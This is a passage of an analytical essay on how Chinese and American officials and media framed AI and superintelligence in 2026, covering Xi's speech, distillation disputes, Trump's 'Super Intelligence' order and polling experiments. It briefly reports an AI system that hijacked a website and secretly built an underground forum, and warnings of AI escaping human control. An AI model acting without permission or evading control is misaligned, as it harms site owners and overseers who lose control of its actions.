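The proposed remedy also fits Lamb's assumption badly. If AI really improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes decisive, a country running last month's free model will still fall behind whoever has the best one. Sharing works much better if progress is gradual, but then nobody needs to fear a decisive lead. The argument for sharing is still good commercially for Chinese companies, whose models are free to download. Two weeks later, China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) made the same argument, saying that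 open models would keep "corporate tech giants" from having sole possession of AI. Its summary did not mention self-improvement.

### Xi's four questions

Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July. *People's Daily* had prepared its readers three days earlier with a commentary by Huan Yu Ping (2026), which asked countries to give up "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games". The full speech appeared in the newspaper's overseas edition, which is in Chinese and serves readers outside the mainland (人民日报 (2026), the newspaper's Chinese name). In it, Xi put four questions to the world:

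- When machines begin to think, how should people live with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can people ensure security?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the gap between countries grows, how can everyone benefit?

Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, and that the faster it advances, the more promptly governments should improve their measures against losing control. China had used the phrase about human control since 2023. The reference to losing control is more notable because the official explanation of the party's 2024 call for AI safety did not mention it. However, the Chinese word for losing control can describe any situation that becomes unmanageable, so Xi was not necessarily referring to a rogue superintelligence.

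State journalists then adapted the speech for different readers. Xinhua, the state news agency, told its Chinese audience that AI should be a "trusted tool" and a fine horse that runs fast and steadily. It listed China's regulations and repeated Xi's objection to countries that define national security too broadly or put their own security above everyone else's.

The question about ethics might have led to superintelligence, but in the overseas edition Wang Meihua answered it with an essay on students who let AI do their homework. Wang compared taking AI's conclusions to eating bread that somebody else has chewed, which feeds you but builds no muscle.

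Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by *People's Daily*, used the same questions in its English edition to introduce a long list of Chinese successes. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) mention Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and that has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and note that six of the world's ten biggest applicants for generative-AI patents are headquartered in China. They discuss safety, citing a test of 38 models on 313 dangerous scientific questions, but they treat good governance as something China can offer because it is strong. They do not answer the question about thinking machines.

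### State security and American warnings of extinction

In early September 2026, the Chinese edition of Global Times summarised a report by the American outlet Axios on three Anthropic researchers who had publicly warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. Guangming Online, another state-linked site, carried the summary on 10 September, and the translator David Cowhig (2026) published the passage in English. Global Times kept the researchers' qualification that the danger was not imminent, and in its headline it changed "within this decade" to the vaguer "in the future".

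The coverage therefore presented extinction to Chinese readers as a matter of American opinion. This let editors cover a frightening story without saying whether the Chinese government agreed, and it fitted the idea that American companies were reckless. Beijing soon dismissed the doomsday talk as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026).

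Chen Yixin's article of 13 September was written for another audience again. It appeared in a Chinese-language magazine of the national internet regulator, whose readers include the officials who supervise AI companies. Chen listed six dangers:

1. Hostile forces could use AI to undermine the political system.
2. AI could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and fully automatic.
3. Foreign spies could collect more secrets, and careless users could leak them.
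4. Some countries could monopolise AI in the name of national security.
5. Opaque algorithms and corrupted data could harm public order and trust.
6. AI could transform warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of the six headings is about AI escaping human control. The second danger was the most specific, since Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that finding software flaws was becoming an industry. President Trump's Order 14409 had addressed much the same fear in June. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* also mentions a small Californian team that used AI to build a worm capable of compromising millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most important app. Evidence of this kind seems to have influenced officials in Beijing and Washington more than arguments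 about superintelligence did.

Foreign reporters stressed different parts of Chen's article. Business Standard put the threat to the political system in its headline, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reported the warning alongside China's refusal to slow down. The warning and the refusal are compatible if the main danger is other people's AI, because a country that fears foreign hackers has a reason to improve its own AI.

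Chen was also franker about competition than Chinese writers usually are with foreigners. In Cowhig's translation, the minister calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to mobilise resources nationwide and rely on itself. Xi's conference speech had been about prosperity everyone could share. Chinese leaders may sincerely want both, but foreigners who read only the English-language outlets would miss how prominent rivalry is in advice to Chinese officials.

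Four days later, the ministry publicised a case that did involve AI misbehaving. The state-run China News Service headlined it *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026) (roughly, "AI 'hijacks' website and secretly builds 'underground forum': State Security Ministry discloses details"). AI itself is the culprit in the headline, so Chinese state media were willing to warn the public about systems acting without permission even while Beijing rejected American talk of extinction.

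### Theft or a common practice

The sharpest dispute over how to describe AI concerned distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another, which can give a small, cheap model many of the abilities of a large one. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale", in the words of AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency made a similar charge against Chinese companies in a joint advisory, which also suggested defences to American companies.

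Calling distillation "theft" frames it as a crime with a victim, for which punishment and tighter security are the natural remedies. American companies hear that they should guard their models, and Beijing hears a threat of sanctions. Foreign governments that might prefer a cheap Chinese model hear that it was built on stolen work. That helps the US administration, which wants them to buy complete American systems.

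Chinese outlets responded by presenting distillation as ordinary learning. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an English editorial from August, had already accused the Americans of blaming China while distilling Chinese models. On 16 September *People's Daily* took up the argument in Chinese on page 3, under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which the newspaper often uses for its views on foreign affairs. The pen name gives the commentary more weight than Zeng's interview or Lamb's opinion piece, but it is not a government decision.

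Zhong Sheng calls the accusation baseless and the American position a double standard, because American companies distil too. The charge of a double standard is weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies offer open models for others to build on, so an American company that distils one generally has permission. American companies often forbid distillation in their terms of use. Zhong Sheng attacks those terms as unfair, but that does not show that Chinese companies obeyed them.

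The American word "theft" has problems too. A customer who pays for a model's answers and trains a new model on them may be breaking a contract, but has not copied the original model. How serious this is depends on details that neither government's slogan covers, such as whether the customer used false identities and how much of the new model's ability came from the answers.

*People's Daily* published its own English version, *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (2026), five days later. The argument is the same as in the Chinese text, which the portal ifeng reprinted in full, but some of the wording is milder or less direct.

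| Chinese edition, translated literally | English edition |
|---|---|
| The "old routine" of American hegemony (headline) | "U.S. hegemonic logic" |
| AI is "not the patent of great powers" | AI is "not the preserve of any major country" |
| American companies "distil Chinese models in large quantities" | They use "distillation techniques derived from Chinese models" |
| "Overlord clauses" in user agreements | "Restrictive provisions" |

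The sentence about great powers became the headline in news-agency coverage abroad, worded as "not a monopoly of great powers". The newspaper's Chinese website also printed it above the article, while the English edition left it near the end. The line is a clever appeal to readers in smaller countries, and taken literally it denies China a monopoly as well. However, the same paragraph calls China and the United States the "major AI powers" and makes them responsible for dealing with the risks.

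Both editions kept the threat that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress its companies. Both also offered constructive talks. The English version came out on Monday 21 September, at the start of the week when American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI.

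## Superintelligence becomes an official word, September to December 2026

In September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all AI, including spam filters and systems that nobody has built yet. Two weeks earlier he had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. American officials had seldom used the word before. Once they all had to use it, it became much harder to tell what kind of AI they meant.

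### From "hoax" to the United Nations

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, had warned that AI could lead to human extinction fairly soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted outside audits of AI companies and internationally coordinated guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*.

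Trump answered on 14 September on his social network, Truth Social. Besides the "hoax" remark, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as quoted in The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump framed AI as a race when he wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins", but he didn't say what winning would mean or how anyone would know it had happened. He denied that AI threatened everybody, but still treated losing to another country as a threat. He also made a more serious point, that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. But prosecution comes after the harm, which is too late for the danger Coxon described.

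Trump was using the term "super intelligence" by 21 September (Raw Story (2026), *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*). The next day he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would adopt it, and promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it (Stan (2026), *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He objected that the word "artificial" in the old name "makes intelligence fake" (quoted in Schwartz (2026), *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). But "artificial" there only means that people made the thing, as in "artificial light", which is real light.

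In the same speech Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put the position more calmly to the Security Council on 23 September, arguing against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cyber defence and pursuing people who misuse AI.

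The administration objected to global control of AI but was willing to discuss AI with Beijing. On 26 September the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and planned the next session for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### The order of 29 September

Before ordering US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose between that term and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order cites no other consultation.

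Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. Giella (2026) quotes the order's stated reasons at length in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In short, the order claims that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that they "amplify human ingenuity", which goes far beyond imitating or automating parts of human thinking.

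The first claim is historically doubtful. John McCarthy introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. He and three colleagues wanted to find out how to make machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". They were already imagining what later writers called an intelligence explosion, so their ambitions went well beyond most of the software that agencies must now call Super Intelligence. The second claim fairly describes how many people use AI, but it doesn't support the word "super", because a tool can amplify a person's abilities without exceeding them.

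The order gives Super Intelligence the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. This includes a service that recommends films, but arguably excludes a machine that escaped human control and chose its own objectives, even though most researchers would call such a machine a superintelligence.

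The order is narrower in scope than its tone suggests. The table draws on Stanciuc and on an alert by the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

| Text or speaker | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| New agency letters, websites, reports and policy papers | Agencies must use the new name, as far as the law permits |
| Existing regulations, contracts and grants | None, unless an agency later changes them |
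| Laws that mention AI | None, unless Congress amends them |
| States, companies and journalists | None |

The order therefore mainly changes the term the government uses. The new term doesn't require agencies to build, buy, test or restrict anything.

Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to the text quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks official and corporate promises. An official who applies a law about artificial intelligence can hardly avoid acknowledging the term. The Pentagon's AI futures committee has a similar difficulty, since Congress told it to study "artificial general intelligence". The order applies only as far as the law permits, so the committee can presumably keep the name that Congress used.

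The more consequential part of the order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation defining Super Intelligence. He also had to consider changes to the legal definition of AI. Wiley's lawyers expected the draft to affect several laws, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for federal AI research. Congress could restore the distinction that the order removed by reserving the term for the most capable systems, but simply replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" would write the confusion into law.

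No new definition had taken effect by 6 December, when Giella was still using the old statute to explain the term. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, because the draft was due to the president and he could have delivered it without anyone outside the White House seeing it.

### The accord and the Force

The White House released the order alongside a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Stanciuc lists six business leaders as signatories, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Robles (2026) reported that day, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

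The agreement's status was uncertain from the start. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) cites the trade publication Deadline's description of it as a "morally binding" pact of self-regulation, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no fine. Trump called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while ChinaTechNews called it the "Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment". Inside the Suits found no text of the accord on the White House website on the evening of 5 October.

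The accord later gained some concrete commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls were to follow by 31 January 2027. Outside audits were one of the measures Amodei had asked for in September, when Trump was calling the safety concerns a hoax. Within three months the administration had accepted the idea, but it had not made audits a legal requirement.

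Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, again on Truth Social. It is a committee, not an armed service. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, who run the Pentagon's research, the government's personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission. Putting an intelligence director in charge of AI policy is the kind of shift Leicht warned about in 2025. But the security agencies did not take over the subject entirely, since the trade commission deals with consumers and competition, and the personnel office with hiring.

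The Force had held its first meeting by 16 October. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, described the Force's aim as regulating AI without losing the American lead. Regulating is a striking word for a sympathetic outlet to use less than three weeks after the vice president had presented cooperation as the alternative to regulation.

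### "Too super"

Trump enforced the new vocabulary mostly through his own posts. In early October he called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the order binds only agencies and that the courts limit how far a president can pressure companies and the press. On 27 October Trump promised that "we will be officially BANNING the term" in all relevant documents "and everything else". He had already told agencies to stop using it, but he didn't name a new order or explain what "everything else" covered.

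Trump also began to concede that the technology might be dangerous. Giella quotes him as saying on 4 December that AI "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that". He had made an almost identical remark at least seven weeks earlier. The Russian-language site of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, reported it on the morning of 15 October. It was still the middle of the night in Washington, so Trump had probably said it on 14 October or earlier, a month after the "hoax" post.

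In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview that aired on 8 November, Trump said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country "in a deep second position". According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These remarks are more consistent than they look. In September Trump presented himself as the guardrail. By November he would accept others, provided they did not reduce the United States' lead by much. He had moved from denying the danger to ranking it below the danger of falling behind. That is a real change, since someone who thinks a threat is a hoax has no reason to manage it. But his condition lets any company or official who dislikes a safeguard argue that it would help China, and that argument can be made against almost any safeguard that takes time.

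### One sentence with two meanings

In the same *60 Minutes* interview, Trump said of Xi Jinping:

> President Xi is "all in to SI, as I call it".

If SI means artificial intelligence, as it does in the order, Trump was repeating something well known, since Xi's government wants AI in nearly every part of the economy by 2030. If it means superintelligence, Trump was announcing that China is trying to build machines far more capable than any human. That would be important news, because Western specialists still disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Listeners couldn't tell from the wording which he meant. After a brief interjection from the interviewer, Trump added that he called it SI because "it really is super intelligence", which did not make the first reading more likely.

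Trump's post of 6 November has the same problem. He said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and offered to work with states that wanted to become rich. Under the order's definition he was supporting an industry, but a reader who knows the word from researchers would think he wanted to build what Coxon had warned about.

In print, the official term has a space and capital letters, but writers soon dropped them. Newsweek's headline for Giella's article has "superintelligence" as one word. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's careful legal analysis, uses two words in its main text but one in the summary at the top. The distinction is even harder to preserve in translation. Chinese has no capital letters and puts no spaces between words, so 超级智能 can refer to the American government's spam filters as well as to a superhuman machine. RT translated Trump's term with one Russian word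 in his remark and another in the order, and Russians use both for superhuman AI. An official in Beijing or Moscow who reads only the translation can't tell that the distinction has been lost.

The change also makes word counts, which analysts rely on, unreliable. Chan, for example, counted mentions of AGI in Chinese policy to judge how much Beijing cared about it. Anyone who counts "Super Intelligence" in American documents will find almost none before September 2026 and thousands afterwards, even though what the government is trying to build has not changed. The count can even mislead about the past. Inside the Suits found that the White House fact sheet for the order refers to the previous administration's "SI policies" and to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026. A future reader could easily and wrongly conclude that President Biden had a policy on superintelligence.

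### Supporters, opponents and the uneven switch

Supporters of the name have a better argument than the one about the word "artificial". AI used to mean many programs that were each good at one task, and the industry now sells systems that can handle a wide range of work. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Newsweek that the new name "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way. The argument has some merit because the old label covers both a thermostat's software and a system that can do original mathematics, but the new label also covers both, since the definition didn't change.

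Some companies adopted the term without having to, and it is useful to them because it makes their existing products sound more powerful. Michael Dell advertised "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after Trump signed the order, and Elon Musk wrote on X of "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as".

Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing fits that reading, since Trump adopted the term within days of the companies' calls for a slowdown and presented it at the UN while refusing global controls. If he wanted to calm people, however, "superintelligence" was an odd choice, because campaigners use the word for what they want to prohibit.

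Steven Cash, writing for a group of former national-security officials, objected on constitutional grounds. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026) argues that the president was borrowing the language of technology leaders who discuss AI less as a tool than as an emerging mind that may exceed human abilities. Cash asks who gets to govern AI if it is superior to people, and why Trump seems to think that he alone should. Trump's post about a high-IQ president gives good support to the second question. The first question rests partly on the word "superior", which lost Trump's poll, and the order still describes AI as amplifying human ingenuity.

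Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar, thought the name a distraction. In the summary by ChinaTechNews, Jiang identifies three problems that no new label can solve:

- Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, but most of the gains in productivity have stayed within the technology sector.
- AI handles work that people can write down as explicit rules, but not the unwritten skill of an experienced factory worker.
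- A few large companies steer research towards replacing and monitoring workers when it could be making them more capable.

Jiang's solution is the Chinese policy of spreading open models through ordinary industries. The first and third points are serious economic arguments, though Jiang directs the third mainly at American and other Western companies. The second was already out of date. Jiang describes current models as confined to repetitive tasks such as editing documents and summarising meetings, but by the end of the year AI systems were finding new flaws in widely used cryptography.

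The governor of California, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day. His order of 30 September requires state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". The order matters in practice because many of the leading AI companies are based in California. A hospital there might apply for a federal grant to buy "SI" software, buy it under a contract for "AI", and have to follow state rules on "AI" when using it. Dickey advises organisations not to rush to rename everything, but to work out where the two terms refer to the same systems and where they might not.

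Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote on 1 December that he could "guarantee" that Congress would not use the new term starting the following year. No single member can guarantee that, but the order doesn't bind Congress. Lieu made one exception, for a frontier model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it. This would restore the word's older meaning, though "close to" is open to interpretation.

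Senator Bernie Sanders went much further that week, declaring AI a "national emergency" and calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. This was a securitizing move that Congress had not accepted. The order also complicates such proposals in practice, because a federal agency commenting on a superintelligence ban would be using nearly the same word for its own office software.

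Agencies switched unevenly. On 2 October Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov site and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site's title had changed to "SI.gov" and the site no longer used "AI", though the White House's menu still had one link to "AI.Gov". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, announced it was updating its communications.

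Giella found that officials were mostly complying by December, though inconsistently. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The inconsistency looks more like habit than resistance, since Trump set no date for the change and scientists may well have named their projects before he ordered it.

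### *Qiushi* and the Trump–Xi meeting

While American officials were using "superintelligence" very broadly, it was becoming possible in China to discuss the original idea in front of party officials. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article on an intelligence explosion and human survival. Observers disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy.

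*Qiushi* belongs to the party's Central Committee and is among the most authoritative publications in China, but its articles aren't equally authoritative. It prints speeches by Xi, which officials have to study and apply, and essays by ministers and scholars, which mainly show officials what the party considers fit to discuss. In the ranking of official sources, these essays belong with party newspaper commentary, perhaps near the top of that group.

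The main reason to read the article as a signal is its audience. Zeng Yi's warning about superintelligence had appeared in English, in *China Daily*. *Qiushi* is in Chinese, and its core readers are the people who run the party and the state. Xi had also spoken in July of measures to prevent losing control of AI, so the subject had some support from the leadership.

But the six dangers the state security minister named in September did not include AI escaping human control, and Beijing was refusing American calls to slow down. China's main plans still measure success by how widely people use AI. A new policy on an intelligence explosion would have to be different. It might, for example, require companies to report when AI systems take over their research, or to test whether a model would resist being shut down. Until a ministry takes a step like that, the article is evidence that the party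 is willing to think about the danger, but weaker evidence that it has decided how to respond.

Trump and Xi also met in November, a meeting associated with the phrase "joint guardrails". The two governments understand "guardrails" differently. The Biden administration often used the word for measures to keep competition with China from turning into conflict, and Beijing distrusted the term. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, said it really meant that China should not respond when slandered or attacked. Chinese leaders prefer to say that AI must remain under human control, which sounds like a principle for everyone rather than a limit on one side.

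"Joint" is equally vague. It could mean that each country adopts similar rules at home, that both accept the same limit and let the other check, or only that they keep talking. As a precedent, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no inspections. Trump's remarks that month also narrow the possibilities, since he opposed "robust regulation" and would accept no guardrail that left the United States far behind. A dialogue would meet both conditions, as would a promise about weapons that neither side wants to hand over to AI, but a shared limit on how capable AI may become probably wouldn't satisfy either government.

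### How security agencies described a real discovery

In the first week of December, officials had to tell the public that AI had already done something dangerous by finding mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods.

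Three days before that announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Those standards are meant to resist future quantum computers, and the companies said the new findings did not affect them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat.

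A machine that discovers weaknesses in the world's cryptography is much closer to the older meaning of superintelligence than anything on a list of federal office software. It is also a step towards Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike". Yet the two agencies concentrated on telling network managers which systems are at risk, how soon, and what to do. The NSA called for an upgrade "immediately", but the government had been planning that upgrade for years. Order 14409 also prescribed an ordinary remedy for a serious threat.

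Specific wording also makes officials easier to hold to account. If attackers had exploited the weaknesses the following week, everyone could have seen that the British assessment was wrong. Nobody can check Trump's "too super" in the same way, because he didn't say what would count as too super.

Because nobody named the algorithms, outsiders couldn't judge the danger and had to trust two companies and two governments. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks use online. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, still fell sharply in price.

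## What non-specialists take from official language

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a government's or an army's statements about AGI change what people believe. Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and officials have said many alarming and reassuring things about it, but that doesn't show that their statements caused the unease. The closest experiments suggest that a single message about an AI race does little to change people's policy preferences, but they don't show what months of repetition might do.

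### How to tell whether framing works

The best test is random assignment, in which researchers divide people into groups by chance, give each group a different message and ask everyone the same questions. Because chance made the groups alike to begin with, a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the messages. But the result applies to people who had to read the message, usually once and with nobody arguing back. A real audience may ignore a speech, hear the other side an hour later, or hear the same phrase every day for a year. To learn whether officials are persuasive, researchers must also vary the speaker and the message separately, or they can't tell which had the effect.

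Pollsters can't control who hears a president's speech, but they can estimate its effect by questioning people before and after it and comparing them with people who didn't hear it. Suppose that the government of Norland, the fictional country from earlier examples, broadcasts a warning about AGI. The share of people who fear AGI rises from 40% to 52% in regions that receive the broadcast, and from 40% to 49% in a region where the transmitter has failed. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the broadcast accounts for 12 − 9 = 3 points of the increase, and the other 9 came from something that affected both groups, such as news of an accident.

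Researchers can also trace a phrase from a speech to news reports and then to people's own answers. This works best with unusual phrases that have a clear starting date. It shows that a message reached people, but not that it persuaded them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who summed up the case for competing with China as "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Stewart had clearly heard the race argument, but she brought it up to reject it.

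### Experiments with messages about AI

Researchers ran the closest experiment in 2018, as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they began by telling everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

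- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. This article quoted Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all. This one quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Everyone then gave their opinion of two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

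The official's message had no detectable effect on either answer, and neither did Hawking's. Musk's warning lowered average agreement with military investment by 27%, which the researchers also described as a slight decrease. This doesn't mean that 27% of readers changed sides. The drop might also be due to chance. Three messages and two questions make six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be roughly 26%.

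The result for the official is weaker evidence than it looks, because all participants had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured what an official's call for investment adds to race framing, and provides little evidence about the effect of race framing itself. With only about 500 people in each group, it could also have missed a small effect.

The answers show that many Americans didn't see military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives, the way race framing presents them. People who wanted more military investment were barely less likely to want cooperation with China (correlation −0.05).

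Opinions about policy may be harder to change than beliefs about facts. The propaganda that Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested nearly doubled agreement with its claims, but many readers had probably never considered those specific claims, while most people already have some view of China. An official might therefore find it easier to convince people that China is months from AGI than to make them want an arms race.

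Gallup found some evidence that believing a rival is ahead could increase support for autonomous weapons. When it asked Americans whether the United States should develop AI weapons that work autonomously, 39% were in favour and 48% were against. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first. Most of the messages in 2018 produced a much smaller change, but Gallup asked people to assume the rival's lead, whereas an official has to persuade them of it. If Americans believed a false claim that China was ahead, it could still win their support for weapons they would otherwise oppose.

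Two small online experiments concerned superintelligence. One asked 39 Americans a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of it. The other asked 40 Americans to imagine being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither significantly changed participants' attitudes to international cooperation, but groups that small can reveal only very large effects.

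A warning about catastrophe can have a stronger effect on people who choose to hear it. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard University event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligence. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it.

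The Harvard survey had no comparison group, but anything else is unlikely to have changed so many minds in an hour or two. The larger problem is that the participants had chosen to attend, and 93% of them already thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority. They also answered immediately after the event, when the speakers' arguments were fresh, and it is not known what they thought a month later.

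*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a better design for this kind of question. The researchers randomly assigned people to read articles that described AI systems in either human or plainer terms, and surveyed them before and after. A fifth group read about severe, large-scale dangers from AI, to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. The 2018 experiment had no such check, so it is hard to know whether the official's argument was weak or the article was too short.

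None of these studies closely matches a president or an army newspaper talking about AGI. The 2018 experiment tested statements about military AI from an unnamed official, years before ChatGPT. Its readers probably had less fixed opinions of AI and should have been easier to persuade, which makes the lack of effect somewhat more surprising. But a famous politician whom people already love or hate could have much more influence than an anonymous official, in either direction. It is also unclear how long any effect would last. In experiments with newspaper opinion articles on other subjects, a good part of the effect remained a month later, so it would not necessarily fade within days.

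### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. The interviews began ten days after President Trump called AI safety concerns a hoax and ended the day before he renamed AI by executive order. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results, which have a margin of error of 2.9 points. The table compares them with RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025).

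| Source | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labow | Is AI in the United States developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace |
| Labow | Do you approve of how Trump is dealing with AI? | 31% approve |
| Labow | Which party do you trust to do a better job on AI? | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |
| RAND | How important is it for the United States to be the world leader in AI? (0–10) | 37% gave it 10, and 72% at least 6 |
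| RAND | How concerned would you be if China became the world leader in AI? (0–10) | 38% gave it 10, and 72% at least 6 |

RAND concluded that Americans agreed with the White House that AI is a race the country must win. But the question about American leadership doesn't mention a race or ask people to give anything up for that leadership. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly less than half said so of competing with China, which ranked last of the six goals in the Fortune article. Most Americans seem to want their country to lead in AI, but other goals matter more to them.

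The White House's AI Action Plan can't have caused the opinions RAND found, because RAND did its survey before the plan came out. By then, Trump had already promised American "dominance" in AI and DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could compete, so either might have influenced them. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It concluded that this worry came mostly from respondents' general view of China. If that is right, a speech about AI would change that worry less than a dispute over trade or Taiwan would.

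Americans were already impressed by Chinese AI before officials began talking about AGI. In the 2018 survey, 52% of those asked about China called its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research.

The public doesn't always follow the White House on China. The Chicago Council's *Poll* (2018) found that only 39% of Americans considered China's rise a critical threat, even as Trump and his vice president were condemning China in major speeches. By 2020 more than half did, but the intervening trade war and pandemic make it very hard to say how much the speeches contributed.

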